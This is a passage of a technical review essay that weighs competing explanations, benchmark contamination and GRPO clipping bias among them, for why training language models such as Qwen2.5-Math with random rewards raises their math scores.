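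Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards work on Qwen. In the version published in March 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, they recommended that future studies use uncontaminated tests and, where feasible, several model families.

That recommendation is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also has no algebra, geometry or word problems, and its answers are long decimals. The experiment also used different training problems and a different reward.

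MATH-500 and RandomCalculation also differ in difficulty. Without the template, the untrained model gets most MATH-500 questions right but almost never earns the full reward on RandomCalculation. If random rewards merely strengthen what a model already tends to do, they should help more on MATH-500 even if the model has memorised nothing. The clipping explanation that Wu and colleagues favour works this way. It requires only that the model already gives the right answer a high probability, which can happen because the model has memorised the answer or because the question is easy.

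Results from other models show that random rewards can raise a score without contamination, though contamination may still explain much of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In *Mirage or Method?*, a separate team (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the partial-question test to Qwen2.5-7B on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks. The model completed none of the questions in one category, yet random rewards raised its score there from 27.2% to 53.6%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards can also improve some versions of OLMo2 on newly generated arithmetic problems.

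### From memorized questions to higher scores

Qwen2.5-Math would have memorised any benchmark questions before reinforcement learning, but at that point it still scored only about 50% with the default prompt. If recall produced the gain, something must have kept the model from using earlier what it had memorised.

The chat template is a plausible explanation for why training with random rewards raised the score. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it found the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template but only 20.2% with it. The template marks the fragment as a finished message, which may make the model less likely to complete it. Training with random rewards could have taught the model to respond as it does without the template, which would include giving memorized answers.

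But removing the template also helps on questions the model can't have memorized. On LiveMathBench, it raised the untrained model's average score over 16 attempts from 5.8% to 9.5%. The gain is only 3.7 percentage points, but it is proportionally larger than the rise from 48.8% to 68.5% on MATH-500. The template apparently lowers scores partly for reasons unrelated to recall.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training, using a measure of shared wording on which identical texts score 1. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both the five-step and ten-step arithmetic problems. They take the higher score as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised solutions. However, the scores could also differ without memorisation, because solutions to a standard algebra problem tend to resemble one another and an early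 slip in a long calculation changes all the numbers that depend on it.

A more informative test would sort the MATH-500 questions by whether the untrained model could complete them, then check whether the gain came mostly from those it could. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two Alibaba researchers, did something close to the reverse in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They took the questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before spurious-reward training and right afterwards, and showed the untrained and trained models only the openings. On MATH-500, the trained model was better at completing these questions and at answering them. On LiveMathBench, there was no clear improvement.

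The team had picked questions that the trained model could answer, which partly explains its better answers. Its better completion of the question text is harder to explain this way.

### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan and colleagues then looked for signs of recall using the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. A model that gives each token in a text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number.

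As Qwen was trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, meaning it predicted them better, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo2, both rose. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen was learning a shortcut from questions to memorized answers, and that this weakened its general command of language.

This fits the recall explanation, but there are others. Reinforcement learning adjusts how a model writes responses, not how well it predicts questions, so the full-text figure could get worse as a side effect. The answers could also become more predictable because the model was getting more of them right, while Llama and OLMo2 were not. The perplexity of LiveMathBench answers stayed high, but that test is also much harder. Without the template, the untrained model got 7% of it right, compared with 72% of MATH-500.

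Yan and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the change took place. Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text in 28 layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. The researchers ran the untrained model but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the trained model. If the untrained model then gives the trained model's correct answers, the activations at that layer contain what it needs to produce them.

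Replacing the output of the layers' MLPs recovered more accuracy than replacing the attention parts. MLPs process each token separately, and many researchers regard them as a store of facts, while the attention parts move information between tokens. Recovery was high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to the signal.

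The patching results alone don't identify layers 18 to 20 specifically, since recovery was also high in earlier layers. The pattern was missing in Qwen3-8B, even though that model also shows signs of contamination. The team's case for these three layers therefore depends on other measurements, including one in which the internal processing of "leaked" and "stable" questions diverged most at those layers.

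In a further test, restoring the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model lowered its accuracy on the "leaked" MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. Restoring only those in layers 21 and 22 lowered it to 92%. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training.

Yan and colleagues labelled a question "leaked" if it went from wrong to right during training. The label did not require that the question be found in the training data or that the model could complete it. But a question can also go from wrong to right because the model has learned the answer format, has stopped repeating itself or was lucky. In the same experiment, the untrained model got 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 questions right, although by that definition it should have got them all wrong. It could evidently already answer many of them under slightly different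 conditions.

It is also unclear whether MinervaMath is contaminated. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply under spurious rewards. But in the audit by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each, and Tu and colleagues found the same rate. The model may have been trained on reworded versions of the questions, which the audit would miss. Still, restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the "leaked" MinervaMath questions by 16 points, compared with 12 on MATH-500. If the model hasn't memorised MinervaMath, those layers must be doing something other than recalling answers.

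### Turning the neurons up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control the supposed recall directly. In each layer, they picked the ten neurons that were most active and most strongly favored the tokens of the correct answer. They then multiplied those neurons' activity by a fixed factor while the model wrote its response. The effect was largest at layer 18, where reducing the activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4. Results on the clean set showed no consistent pattern.

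These effects are small compared with the gain of more than 20 points that spurious rewards produced on MATH-500. The team also used the correct answers to choose neurons that favor them, so boosting those neurons could raise accuracy whether the model had memorized an answer or worked it out. The team's results for all 28 layers are also noisy. Accuracy ranges from 32.5% to 57.5%, with large swings even in layers that supposedly play no part in recall.

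A more selective version gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to flag questions that looked leaked, based on the activations at layer 19, and turned down 50 neurons only for those questions. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, but none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

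With the neurons turned down, the trained model got 19 of the 128 questions wrong again, about 15%. Even that figure may overstate the role of recall, because the model had answered all 128 correctly beforehand, so any disturbance could only lower the score. But the team suggests that recall is partly spread across other layers, in which case turning down neurons in one layer would miss some of it.

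## Why random rewards can change a model at all

On average, random rewards should leave a model unchanged. If 14 of its 16 answers to a question are right, coin flips will typically reward seven right answers and one wrong one, and penalize the same mix. Every answer therefore has an expected advantage of zero.

The policy gradient is the direction in which small changes to a model's parameters would raise its expected reward fastest. When every answer earns 0.5 on average, no change can raise the expected reward, so the gradient is zero.

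But the individual updates in a run are not zero, and they can add up, just as a gambler betting on fair coin flips rarely ends up even. This drift would raise the score in some runs and lower it in others. If random rewards raise it consistently, something must favor one direction, and Shao and colleagues suggest that it is the clipping in GRPO.

### How clipping could favor likely tokens

Clipping depends on $\rho$, the ratio of a token's current probability to its original probability. With a clip range of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once $\rho$ passes 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

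Let $\mu$ be the average upward push, which is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size. Since the expected advantage is zero, the average downward push is also $\mu$. For a fair coin and groups of 16, $\mu$ is about 0.48. The expected gradient for a token is then

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le\rho\le 1.2\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

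Between the limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes continue, so the token's probability tends to come back down. Below 0.8, the reverse happens.

Clipping affects high-probability tokens differently because a probability can't exceed 1. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit its ceiling, so clipping never pulls it down, though it can still push the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Any token above 0.83 can't reach its ceiling. The limits move with the token's probability from one round to the next, so small upward pushes could add up over hundreds of rounds.

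Wu and colleagues use this to explain why random rewards helped on MATH-500 but not on their new arithmetic problems. They found that the model assigns high probabilities to correct MATH-500 answers, which they attribute to memorization, while a probability of 0.5 is typical for the ten-step arithmetic problems.

The derivation gives the direction of the bias but not its size. A token with probability 0.85 gets the extra push only if its probability drops below 0.68 within a single round. Otherwise, clipping does not affect it. The pushes also apply to answers to the training questions, so they could only indirectly make a memorized MATH-500 answer more likely.

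Strengthening what a model already tends to do helps only if those tendencies are good, which is how Shao and colleagues explain why other models don't benefit. For example, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right in only 21% of those, compared with 40% of its responses in prose.

### Training without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's training answers rose, and the model wrote code more often. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant.

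The researchers removed the effect of clipping in three ways. The first deleted clipping from the training objective. The other two left it in but made only one update per round instead of eight, either by using all 1,024 answers in that update or by generating only 128. The model being updated is then the same one that wrote the answers, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

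Standard training gained about 21 points, while none of the three alternatives produced a reliable gain. Without clipping in the objective, results varied widely between random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Some of these runs reached high scores, but on average they did not improve meaningfully. The runs with one update per round stayed within a fairly narrow range.

Those steadier runs are weak evidence for the clipping explanation because they made only an eighth as many updates per step. After 650 steps, such a run has made only as many updates as a standard run makes in about 81, and random rewards work slowly even with clipping. Fewer updates also leave less room for drift. Removing clipping from the objective is the fairer comparison, and it shows that a large gain can sometimes happen by chance.

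Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training algorithms with random rewards, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the MATH dataset. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, are designed to follow the true policy gradient. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. REBEL takes pairs of answers and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference in their rewards. The other two, PPO and GRPO, use clipping.

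RLOO and REBEL raised the score when the rewards were correct and left it flat when they were random. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably even with random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

The team also tried a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, here equally good on average. A basic policy-gradient method developed no bias toward either option, while GRPO came to favor whichever was more likely at the start. The clipping explanation predicts this bias, which appeared even though the problem involves no language or memorized answers.

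GRPO made the model worse on one seed, which is harder to explain if clipping reliably helps. Training may have strengthened some of the model's bad tendencies in that run, but ordinary drift could also have made it worse.

### The case against clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports nearly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in several independent runs. The model's MATH-500 score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or roughly four in a 4,096-token answer, and at most 0.2%.

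The team also calculated that, under its settings, the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

The ratio of 17 between the unclipped signal and the correction from clipping doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because it ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped signal averages out to zero, while a bias keeps pushing the same way. Suppose each answer contributes a steady push of 1 and a random push of 17 in either direction. After $n$ answers, the steady pushes add up to $n$, but the random ones typically add up to only about $17\sqrt{n}$. The steady part is larger after about 300 answers, and a single round in Shao and colleagues' experiments had 1,024. This doesn't show that clipping is responsible, because the real correction from clipping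 may partly cancel too.

The training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation. Both teams used the same model, training questions, group size, clip range and learning rate, and neither penalized drift from a reference model. One known difference is that Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default prompt, while the other team used the default prompt of a training library called verl. Both prompts ask for a boxed answer, but moving such an instruction can change this model's score before training by 14 points.

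Chance is another likely reason for the disagreement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* averages six runs when it compares models. If individual runs typically differ from their average by 10 points, the standard error is about 4 points for an average of six runs and about 6 points for the difference between two such averages. With so few runs, two careful teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about clipping.

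The papers do agree that clipping makes the model more predictable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* measures this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible responses and low when it concentrates that probability on a few. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores improved in some runs of both kinds. So scores can improve without the model becoming more predictable, and becoming more predictable doesn't guarantee an improvement.

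The team's analysis of entropy also shows how random updates can have a systematic effect even without clipping. Their first-order effects cancel, but a smaller effect remains that depends on the square of the step size. In a choice between two options, this effect lowers entropy if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82 and raises it if the probability is higher, so a model that is already very confident tends to become less confident.

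Clipping may also help by keeping training stable. *Checking the Checkers* reports that restoring clipping raised the score by about 6 points in an experiment with partly wrong rewards. Those rewards still carried some information, so the result doesn't show that clipping can produce a gain when rewards are purely random.

### A distilled Llama model

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also challenges the idea that random rewards work only on contaminated Qwen models. Its main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 the updates became extremely large and the score dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, even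 though it may be contaminated too.

The result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination. According to the paper, both the Llama base model and the teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Llama3.1-8B completed few MATH-500 questions in the audit by Wu and colleagues, though, so any memorized material may have come mostly from the teacher.

The team's own explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. Take a group of $G$ answers, of which $n_c$ are right. With correct rewards, subtracting the group's average from each reward leaves the right answers with a combined signal of

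$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

The team defines the damage from random rewards as the part of this signal that the right answers lose, and shows that the expected damage is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ when $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right. With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right.

But the two formulas are the same. Correct rewards would have provided a signal of 4 with 8 right answers and 1.75 with 14. Random rewards reduce the expected signal to zero in both cases, so the stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain from correct rewards.

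The calculation is more useful for explaining why stronger models train more smoothly, though it doesn't explain why their scores would go up. The variance of the damage is 1 with 8 right answers and 0.44 with 14, so chance changes the stronger model less.

### Ability on the task

*Mirage or Method?* (August 2025) proposes that random rewards help when a model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test questions. The study measures this ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. A model that gets 4 of 16 samples right has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 73%. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@4 can often solve the problem within four attempts, but not reliably in one.

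The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math and logic problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For math, the team used the same DeepScaleR questions as Shao and colleagues. The table shows some of the scores before and after training. Operation and Counterfactual are two categories of KOR-Bench, and BBH is another set of reasoning tasks.

| Model | Test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
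|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BBH | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |

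Random rewards lowered Llama's score on MATH-500 but raised its score on Operation by 8.8 points, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the model family. Contamination probably doesn't explain the gain, because the Llama base model couldn't complete a single Operation question, even when given the first 80% of the question's text.

The pattern has exceptions. The study classes Qwen as weak on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, yet random rewards raised its score there from 1.5% to 10.2%. Some of the gains may also come from learning the expected answer format. A reward for format alone added 10.0 points to Qwen's score on Operation, compared with 26.4 for random rewards.

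Training settings matter too. Shao and colleagues found no clear benefit from random rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, while *Mirage or Method?* reports a gain of 16.7 points on MATH-500 for the same model. The second team used twice the learning rate and a looser upper clipping limit of 0.28. The looser limit lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise more, which should weaken the bias toward likely ones. However, the gain is weak evidence on whether clipping was responsible, because there is no matching run without clipping.

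### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo2-7B from different points in its training to see when a model starts to benefit from random rewards. They trained each checkpoint with reinforcement learning for 500 steps on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, using four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones.

After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards raised the score by more than about half a point on average. By the end of pre-training, at 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The model then entered mid-training, which uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the starting score was 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

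The runs behind that average varied widely by seed, so mid-training evidently made large gains possible but not reliable. Four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. The effect also varied as mid-training continued. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

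Mao and colleagues then tested whether stronger models benefit simply because they write more correct answers for random rewards to reinforce. They had two checkpoints each write a set of answers, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with identical random rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times.

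| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other from either set of answers, so the number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. Both checkpoints gained more from the answers written by the mid-training checkpoint, which suggests that the quality of the answers also matters. The best run reached 80.0% after training on answers from a model that was right only 2.5% of the time.

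In another experiment, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version of the prompt kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, while the other contained only random tokens. Both used a later mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5%, with 32 seeds each. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5% on real problems, while every score without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The team saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

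The model therefore didn't need to train on math problems, or recall answers to them, to improve. The instruction may have been enough to bring out a way of responding that the model already had, and some of the random updates may then have strengthened it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be superficial, with the model only learning to produce correct answers more reliably.
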